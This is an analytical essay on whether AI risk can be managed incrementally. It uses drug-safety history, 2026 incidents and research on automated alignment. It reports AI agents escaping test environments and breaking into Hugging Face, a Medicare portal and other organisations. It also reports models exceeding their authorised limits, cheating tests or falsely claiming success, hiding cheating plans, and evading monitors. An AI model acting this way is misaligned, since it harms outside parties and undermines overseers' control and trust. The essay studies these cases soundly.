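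Fixing one problem can also make later ones harder to detect. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning, much of the cheating continued, but the model learned not to write the plans down.

Once a product is in use, harm may come from how people use it as much as from the product itself. A transport company usually knows when one of its vehicles has crashed, and its reputation suffers immediately. With social media, researchers still dispute which harms it causes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble the transport case and others to resemble social media. They note that the mental harm some people suffer from flattering chatbots surprised most observers.

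### From one system to the next

Some lessons from deployment stay useful as models change. OpenAI used human feedback to train its InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions, as part of its long-term alignment research, and customers strongly preferred them to the unmodified GPT-3. Developers still use human feedback to train today's far more capable models.

Other lessons apply only to the system they came from. The long-running model's predecessors usually stopped at restrictions, partly because they lacked persistence. A developer who took this as evidence that they respected the rules would have wrongly expected the next model to stop too. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that OpenAI's systems may differ too much from one another for this. Mowshowitz names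 GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 as past jumps. He expects the most important jumps to come when greater ability both breaks existing safeguards and makes their failure more dangerous.

Even when developers can learn from a failure, its effects can spread before they contain it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had published, but other researchers had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition drew on them. The leak was harmless but could not be undone. In other incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems.

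Developers can repair some faults quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model three days after release, because it had made the model excessively flattering. Automatic safeguards can act even faster. In the "flash crash" of 2010, high-speed trading programs probably helped send American share prices down within minutes. Because the market recovered, regulators were able to introduce new circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of trials and improvements, since safety limited how quickly each round of trials could grow. Frontier developers work through several generations of models in a small fraction of that time. Recursive self-improvement would shorten the time between generations further, leaving less time to repair faults, though AI systems might speed up the repairs as well.

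### Harm without an accident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how some harm might build up without any event that a developer would call a failure. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. This dependence gives institutions a reason to look after people, even where nobody has a vote. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each employer and ministry has a reason to replace people, and each replacement weakens that dependence.

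People would normally use politics to correct an economy that no longer served them. The paper argues that the same process would weaken their political influence, while AI also shaped the culture in which they form their opinions. Eventually they might be unable to reverse the change. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted and none deceived anyone or seized power. Each developer would see satisfied customers and no reason to pause.

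The evidence that people lose influence when institutions no longer need them is mostly theoretical, with some support from states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their taxpayers. Today's employment figures don't show this happening on a large scale. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But they say that if a person has to approve every action, either the approval becomes a formality or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits and monitoring, which can catch a system's errors but would not restore lost influence. The loss might be slow enough to correct, but someone would have to measure it deliberately, because no accident would draw attention to it.

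### The system that nobody can practise on

Developers have so far survived every failure they have learned from. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this will stop being true when developers build a system capable of taking over. Safety methods developed on systems too weak to take over would then have to work the first time, under conditions developers have never been able to test. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back to fix.

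Researchers can give a weaker system a false opportunity to seize power and watch what it does. This helps only if the system believes the opportunity is real, which is harder to achieve as models improve and become better at recognizing tests. A system might also refrain because it expects to fail, in which case the test would reveal little about what it would do if it expected to succeed.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied to a previous version of the argument. He accepts that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, but argues that researchers can learn from experiments and failures before it. Weaker models already deceive people, exploit mistakes in their training and evade monitors, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises and which remedies fail. In other fields, people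 have sometimes succeeded at the first attempt by testing the parts. For example, NASA landed its Curiosity rover on Mars in 2012 with a manoeuvre that it could not rehearse in full on Earth.

NASA's engineers, though, understood the physics and faced no adversary. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's aims develop, and a misaligned system might work against the test. Christiano is still right that developers can learn from weaker systems, but they learn more about which methods to reject than about which to trust. A developer has good reason not to rely on a method for a stronger model if it fails on a weak one, but how far to trust a method that works depends on how much the next model differs. OpenAI's long-running model behaved quite differently from its immediate predecessors.

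## Whether warnings lead to action in time

A warning helps only if people act on it before a worse failure happens. A developer that understands a failure can repair its own model without anyone else's agreement. Changing the rules for every developer takes longer, because somebody has to discover the failure and tell people who have the power to respond, and those people then have to agree on the cause and act.

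### How two disasters changed American drug law

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had checked the flavour, but nobody had tested whether the solvent was poisonous, and US law did not require a test. In mid-October the Food and Drug Administration heard of deaths and sent nearly all its field staff to find the remaining bottles. Carol Ballentine, in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), reports that they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons produced. The rest killed over 100 people, about a third of them children.

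The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", a word reserved for products containing alcohol, and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no federal law. A stronger bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In June 1938, less than ten months after the first sales, President Roosevelt signed a new act that required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

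The danger of thalidomide took much longer to recognize. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in October 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. Doctors took four years to connect it with a sharp rise in children born with missing or shortened limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. The usual estimate is that the drug harmed about 10,000 children, about 40% of whom died around the time of birth.

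The 1938 act largely protected Americans from thalidomide, and the United States had 17 known cases of birth defects from the drug. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received the application to sell it in September 1960 and kept asking for better evidence of safety. Early in 1961 she read that it had damaged some adults' nerves, and she asked what it might do to a fetus. The nerve damage was a warning in the full sense, because patients survived it, a doctor reported it, and it pointed to something worse. After newspapers told the story in July 1962, Congress passed a law in under three months that required proof of effectiveness and kept new drugs off the market until the FDA approved them. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced the bill a year earlier, mainly because of drug prices.

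This record supports correcting problems as they appear. The rule passed after the first disaster spared the country that adopted it most of the second. But the first rule came only after more than 100 people had died, and support for the second came from a catastrophe that happened mostly abroad. Congress could pass both laws because the country had survived with its institutions intact, which an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense would not allow.

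The drug cases are also famous because laws followed them, whereas many disasters change very little. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to more policy change than hurricanes did, partly because scientists and engineers had organised around the problem and had proposals ready. The drug bills of 1938 and 1962 also existed before the public demanded them.

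### Hugging Face

On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The test environment was meant to be cut off from the internet, but the agents got out and looked for information that would help them do well on the test. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Mediafax's *Un model aflat în testare de OpenAI a compromis infrastructura*.

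Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the agents to its own tests. Hugging Face did not learn who had attacked it until then, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published independent reports on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began.

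OpenAI's technical report describes earlier incidents in which agents used an internal server to communicate in unexpected ways in May, then compromised it and caused an outage in early July. These incidents could have served as warnings, since nobody was hurt and the behaviour was informative, yet the tests were still running on 11 July. The report also concludes that the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but the company had not applied them in its own laboratory.

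It took longer to agree on why the attack happened than to identify what carried it out. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told WTOP News that people had decided to switch off the safeguards, and that talk of a rogue AI takes pressure off the company.

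These explanations can all be true, but each has a different remedy. A security problem calls for stronger isolation, and a misaligned model calls for better training. If the company's decision was at fault, the remedy may be to let someone outside the company decide when safeguards can be switched off. A company investigating itself has less reason to find fault with its own decision than with its security or its model.

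### The Medicare portal

A quieter breach had already happened in Australia. On 19 June (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept its access.

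Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

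OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to tell anyone. The news then took nine days to move through the government. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but those nine days suggest that even a developer's prompt report can sit unread.

| Case | Harm or intrusion began | Cause identified | Resulting national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide | September 1937 | October 1937 | June 1938 |
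| Thalidomide | On sale from October 1957 | November 1961 | October 1962 (United States) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | Bill expected in early 2027 (Australia) |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | None by 4 December 2026 (United States) |

It is too early to call the American response slow by historical standards. A law passed by the end of April 2027 would match the pace of the 1938 drug law. But the drug on sale in June 1938 was the one chemists had analysed the previous autumn, whereas frontier developers may replace their leading models several times while Congress considers a bill.

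### What the developers did

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes it to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

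OpenAI also extended its monitoring to more of its internal work. Automatic classifiers now inspect the activity of its most capable models when they use tools, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a likely serious violation is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

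The repairs were incomplete. On 20 September, about a month after the announcement, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and again paused training of its most capable models. This time the company set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of agents escaping, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. The company fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October. It said the exercise had revealed no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

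On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

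Besides giving up training time, OpenAI put off selling shares to the public. Sam Altman said it would not do so in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). At the end of September the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This is the best example from 2026 of a warning working as it should, because a test found the fault and the company held the model back before customers had it. However, the original Astra had gone out to its first customers on 3 September, between the training pause and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

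Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting such tests prevents further accidents but also removes one way of finding out what a model can do.

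### What governments did

The US Senate considered several proposals before the November elections. On 16 September, Republican senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected that the requirement could also cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy answered that another study could delay action further, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so the bill's failure is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would have voted.

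Another bipartisan bill focused on reporting incidents. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought this was the wrong place to start. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. He worried about swarms of AI agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital. He dismissed talk of human extinction in the same interview, so his objection to waiting did not depend on the most extreme risks.

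Talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). A Republican objection then blocked Warner's own safety bill, which he promised to keep pushing (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). The companies signed the voluntary White House Accord the same week. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach earlier in September. The Federal Trade Commission also confirmed an inquiry into the leading developers, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

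Voters then changed who controls Congress. More than half of those in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). From January 2027, Democrats, who are generally keener on regulation, will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and about 290 representatives. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that several bills were circulating, some with support from both parties, but that there was no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

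Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. A similar deadline for telling victims would have helped Australia somewhat. If it had run from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 14 August instead of 10 September, which would have cut the time between the breach and the email from 83 days to 56. Almost all of the remaining time was what OpenAI took to discover the breach. A reporting deadline does not shorten that time, and may lengthen it if it discourages companies from looking for breaches.

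Australia's government has moved further than America's. Parliament set up a bipartisan committee on AI in August, before OpenAI told anyone in Canberra about the breach. In October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support compulsory reporting, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. A week later, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to have early access to any new model trained in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

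On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes a plan to make companies report misbehaving models immediately and open them to evaluation, with a new regulator to enforce the rules through heavy penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review only asks officials to consider reporting requirements and creates no new duty. The government expects to bring a bill to parliament in early 2027 but has given no date for the duties to begin, according to dpa's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*. Australia has therefore made a firm political commitment but has not yet changed companies' legal obligations.

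### Two readings of 2026

Supporters of incremental management can point to limited harm and rapid improvement. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted in November that none of the incidents disclosed by leading developers had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI needed up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach in June and nine days to trace the July attack to its own agents, but it appears to have stopped the September escape within about a day. The company also paused valuable work twice and held back a model. Governments sometimes act before anyone has died. Australia is preparing a law after a breach in which nobody is known to have lost personal data.

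The improvement is real but hard to measure from three cases. OpenAI was already watching the September model's training run closely, and the average leaves out incidents that nobody detected. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It deserves credit for searching its records, but the search also showed how much had gone unnoticed. OpenAI began the wider search after the attack on Hugging Face, which was skilled enough to detect an intruder and independent enough to announce it. If those agents had attacked a less capable organisation, the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden for longer.

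Critics of the default also object that others bore the risk while OpenAI controlled the response. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI decided when to tell Australia, how long to pause and when its repairs were good enough. It acted more responsibly than the law required, but a company with less money or a closer rival might not. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, said, "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures."

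The favourable reading fits how the companies acted after they discovered a problem, while the critical one fits the time before discovery and the slow progress of binding rules. This combination was good enough for failures as limited as those of 2026, but it would be much less reassuring against a system that tried to stay hidden or keep its access. The Medicare agent was looking for some spending figures, and as far as OpenAI could tell it did nothing more with the portal, although for up to 54 days nobody could have stopped it.

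## Whether safety research can keep pace with capability

Developers can repair faults after they appear, but incremental management also needs research that makes each new system safe before people rely on it. That research has to advance about as fast as the systems do. Many people who are comfortable with the default expect it to keep pace, since nobody wants an AI system that works against its owner.

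### Why some researchers expected success

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed four researchers who thought AI would probably be safe without extra effort from longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. One of the four, Rohin Shah, summarised the conversations in his newsletter. All four found the traditional arguments for catastrophe unconvincing and thought sudden jumps in capability unlikely. They expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to work on alignment once there was more evidence of a problem.

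Shah estimated that, without that extra effort, there was about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe. He expected problems to show up early and researchers to solve them properly instead of covering them up. He also thought racing was a bad choice for each developer, because it brought a little more power but also a little more risk of extinction. If capability jumped suddenly, he put the chance of such a catastrophe at 70%, with much less confidence. The two figures are consistent only if he gave a sudden jump at most a one-in-seven chance, so his optimism depended heavily on expecting gradual progress.

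Paul Christiano listed several ways the argument that AI will lead to disaster could fail. There might be no real problem, a modest effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. He estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve that loss. Adam Gleave thought there was roughly a 10% chance that alignment was as hard as MIRI suggested. The economist Robin Hanson expected advanced AI to take centuries. He thought safety work would achieve more once there was a concrete design to work on, so about a hundred people should watch the problem in the meantime.

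Karnofsky has described how companies might stumble into either catastrophe or success. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field working on existential risk from AI stops growing and discovers nothing surprising.

In his account, developers first have to build systems of roughly human ability that do what people intend. This could be easy if training seldom rewards deception, if doing what a supervisor wants comes naturally to models that have learned human concepts from text, and if those models don't develop ambitious goals of their own. Developers then have to keep stronger systems safe and stop careless rivals from releasing dangerous ones. By that stage, large numbers of aligned systems could help by doing alignment research, closing security holes or demonstrating the danger clearly enough to persuade governments.

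Karnofsky considers three main objections. AI could quickly outgrow its supervisors, human-level ability might come with misaligned ambitions, and a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. But if each independently had a 40% chance of being right, there would be only a 22% chance that all three were wrong. His argument therefore supports some hope of getting through by luck, and he presents it as a reason to work harder.

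### How the premises have held up

Progress has been gradual enough for developers to see many failures before a catastrophe, as Shah predicted. Hanson's timeline of centuries is hard to reconcile with AI systems that already run research experiments by themselves. Progress may be less gradual over the next few years. In *AI #193*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's warning, in its filing to sell shares, that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

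The premise about accurate training has weakened. Karnofsky was encouraged that the leading models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, but guessed this would change. Developers now train models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, and these models sometimes earn rewards by cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from developers' 2026 system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Models are more likely to cheat on impossible tasks, so these rates are much higher than users would see in ordinary work.

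Tests before release have also missed serious faults. After its models broke into outside organisations, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. However, it found that one contributing fault, biased reasoning, was less common in its newer models.

People who work on alignment disagree about what the fairly good behaviour of today's models implies. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", but its author is very worried about future ones.

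Christiano has become much more alarmed. In a series of lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This figure isn't directly comparable with his 10% from 2019, because that measured lost value on the course he then expected. But he also calls the risk "exceptionally high" under realistic policies. In 2019 he said he might change his mind if an AI system behaved well until it saw a chance to turn on people, and then failed to do lasting harm. He now thinks the attack on Hugging Face unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, although the agents involved did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take full control.

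### Comparing the rates

METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI capability, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the horizon doubles roughly every four months, which would make it eight times as long in a year. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the latest part of the trend is uncertain.

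There is no comparable measure of safety. Developers publish scores on tests for deception, flattery and other faults, but these do not show how fast safety is improving overall. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, note that researchers have to adapt the tests to each model, because old tasks become too easy for more capable models. A rising score can also mean that a model has become better at recognising tests. The AI Safety Index grades companies' practices, not how safe their models are.

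A more useful measure would be the chance of serious misbehaviour per hour of unsupervised work. If it were 0.1%, a 16-hour task would go seriously wrong 1.6% of the time. If the horizon grew eightfold in a year and people assigned tasks of 128 hours, the figure would be 12%. To keep the risk per task constant, researchers would have to halve the hourly rate every four months, and cut it faster still if longer tasks let models do more damage. Developers' monitoring records may contain some of the data, but no public series lets outsiders compare one model with the next.

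Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, says that capabilities work receives more than 100 times as much investment as safety work, but gives no source for the figure. Even an accurate ratio would not determine whether safety research can keep pace, because a cheap discovery can make many systems safer and some research advances both safety and capabilities. Still, a large imbalance makes safety research less likely to keep up without a deliberate effort.

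### Giving alignment research to AI

Leading developers hope to close the gap by having AI do much of the alignment research. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks better training signals will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He sees a similar hope in the field's current plans, that AI systems will find a solution while AI research is speeding up.

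Bowkis and his co-authors, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe how such a plan might work. Developers first build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and look for faults in other models. They check that these agents aren't scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim. The agents then work with human researchers on the next, more capable model. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely that model is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new model, and it helps assess its successor.

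At first, people choose the questions, decide what the experiments show and write the assessment. Later, the agents take over these jobs too, and people review the results much as a funder reviews the work it has paid for.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, explains why some alignment work is easier to automate. An agent can run experiments by itself once someone has given it a score to improve. Conceptual work, such as deciding what alignment means or which score to use, is harder to automate because there is no reliable way to tell whether an answer is good. A third type of work is making a particular system safer, for example by checking its training data.

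The skills needed for alignment experiments are very close to those needed for making AI more capable, so automation will speed up both. Suppose AI can do 95% of capability research but only 80% of safety research, and does that work ten times as fast as people. Capability research would then be almost seven times as fast as before, and safety research about 3.6 times as fast. The shares are invented, but safety research would fall behind whenever a larger share of it needs human judgement than is the case for capability research.

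### Anthropic's August 2026 experiment

The best evidence that automated alignment research can work comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer. In April 2026, Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In August, Chen and colleagues published a broader test covering ten known faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

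For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. They received a survey of earlier research, a description of the fault, and the names of the tests with the model's starting scores. They did not see the test questions. Each copy wrote a short paper for every method it tried, and a program that trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

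Before a program ran, another copy of Opus 4.8 checked its code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying a stronger model's answers. A second monitor checked that the paper matched the code. A separate evaluator then scored the trained model and rejected it if it had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the agents found improvements for all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one. For every fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. The word "reliably" makes Anthropic's title stronger than the paper's own, which limits the result to "well-characterized"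 failures.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose their own methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

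Anthropic illustrates the difference with deception, where the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%. The best methods were closer than these averages suggest, since Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score partly reflects luck because it was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

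The experiment is stronger evidence for the value of cheap, rapid trial and error than for original insight by the agents. Of their methods for addressing flattery, 98% used one published technique. In a single trial without the literature survey, they scored 21% on flattery, compared with 29% with it. But starting from a human researcher's idea did not improve the agents' results, so they seem able to choose among known approaches without much guidance.

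A smaller trial came closer to the plan of having one model align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general ability. The final comparison also covered only the ten faults and used the same kind of audit on which Sonnet 5 had been improving its results.

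A review of 1,601 methods found that agents had cheated in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, while eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. But Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so a trick that it failed to recognise could have passed every check. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

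Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, or check most other abilities for damage. The agents could also work only on faults for which a test existed. Some faults may appear only after days of independent work, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. The researchers fear that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

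### Who can judge the answers

Dickens calls it a "horrifyingly bad plan" to have AI solve alignment. He thinks companies are admitting that people can't solve the problem in time, then relying on a method of unknown reliability. He doesn't see how the chance of extinction on the current course could be below 25%, though he says he spent little time justifying his claims. The August experiment partly addresses his objection, because automated research now has a track record on faults that people know how to measure, though not on the faults that would decide whether a superintelligence was safe.

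Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that an AI able to solve alignment would have to understand intelligence much better than people do, and would therefore be capable of dangerous deception. People could not tell an honest solution from a deceptive one. If reviewers kept rejecting flawed proposals, the AI would eventually produce one too complicated for them to find the flaw. They add that the field already struggles to tell good plans from bad ones, even though people wrote those plans without trying to fool the reviewers, who had years to think.

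Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar worry without assuming that the AI is deceptive. If training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Separate studies can also share a mistake. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing that a model is scheming. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. If all ten relied on one assumption with a 5% chance of being wrong, and would all fail if it were, the chance would be at least 5%, and an assessment that treated the studies as independent would be far too confident.

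Supporters of automated research can reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A mathematician can check a proof that she could not have found. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* applies this to AI systems that criticise one another. In it, Karnofsky borrows Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a company and has to choose an adult to run it. If the candidates examine one another's claims, the child may have to verify only some simple facts.

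This reply is strongest where there is a clear right answer, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. It is weaker for questions such as whether an experiment on today's model is good evidence about the next one, because experts can disagree about that even after hearing every criticism. Researchers can divide such a question into smaller ones, but some of those will also need judgement, and someone has to combine the answers without counting the same evidence twice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing these methods on problems that only experts can judge. That would show how much the methods help before anyone depends on them for problems that no human can judge.

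Another reply is that the first systems need only be good enough to take over the problem of aligning a superintelligence. Christiano said in 2019 that he wanted to leave the next generation of AI in at least as good a position as people were in then, since it would be better informed and more intelligent. Shah guessed that systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably still think in concepts people could understand, and that people could hand the problem of much stronger systems to them.

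Even small risks add up over many generations of AI. If each generation has a 95% chance of successfully aligning the next, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 60%. For a 95% chance overall, each would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time. The outlook improves if each generation is better at aligning the next. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each time, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%. If the difficulty of aligning stronger systems grows faster than the researchers' ability, that chance is below 60%. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 is only one such step, between models of nearly equal ability, so it cannot show whether the risk will rise or fall.

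"Good enough" also depends on what developers do with the systems they have. Karnofsky points out that limited, fairly safe AI could do huge amounts of alignment research, but could also help build larger and more capable models. Developers would have to prioritize safety until they knew how to make those models safe, but a company with a close rival has a strong reason to use its AI systems to build the next model instead.

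## What a plan contains that a hope does not

A developer with a close rival is more likely to put safety first if its leaders have already agreed on what would make them stop. People who want careful development disagree about how much anyone can decide in advance, and some doubt that a plan is the right thing to ask for.

### A plan or a playbook

Karnofsky distinguishes a plan from a playbook. People need a plan when they will almost certainly fail unless they reach several goals that nobody would reach by default. His example is starting a company, which never happens if someone does nothing. A playbook is a set of measures that each improve the odds on their own. Karnofsky thinks AI risk calls for a playbook, because he sees some chance of avoiding a takeover even without much further effort.

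Suppose four measures each have an independent 50% chance of working. The chance of success is about 6% if all four have to work and about 94% if any one is enough. Karnofsky's view lies between these extremes, because he expects a little progress on any measure to help a little.

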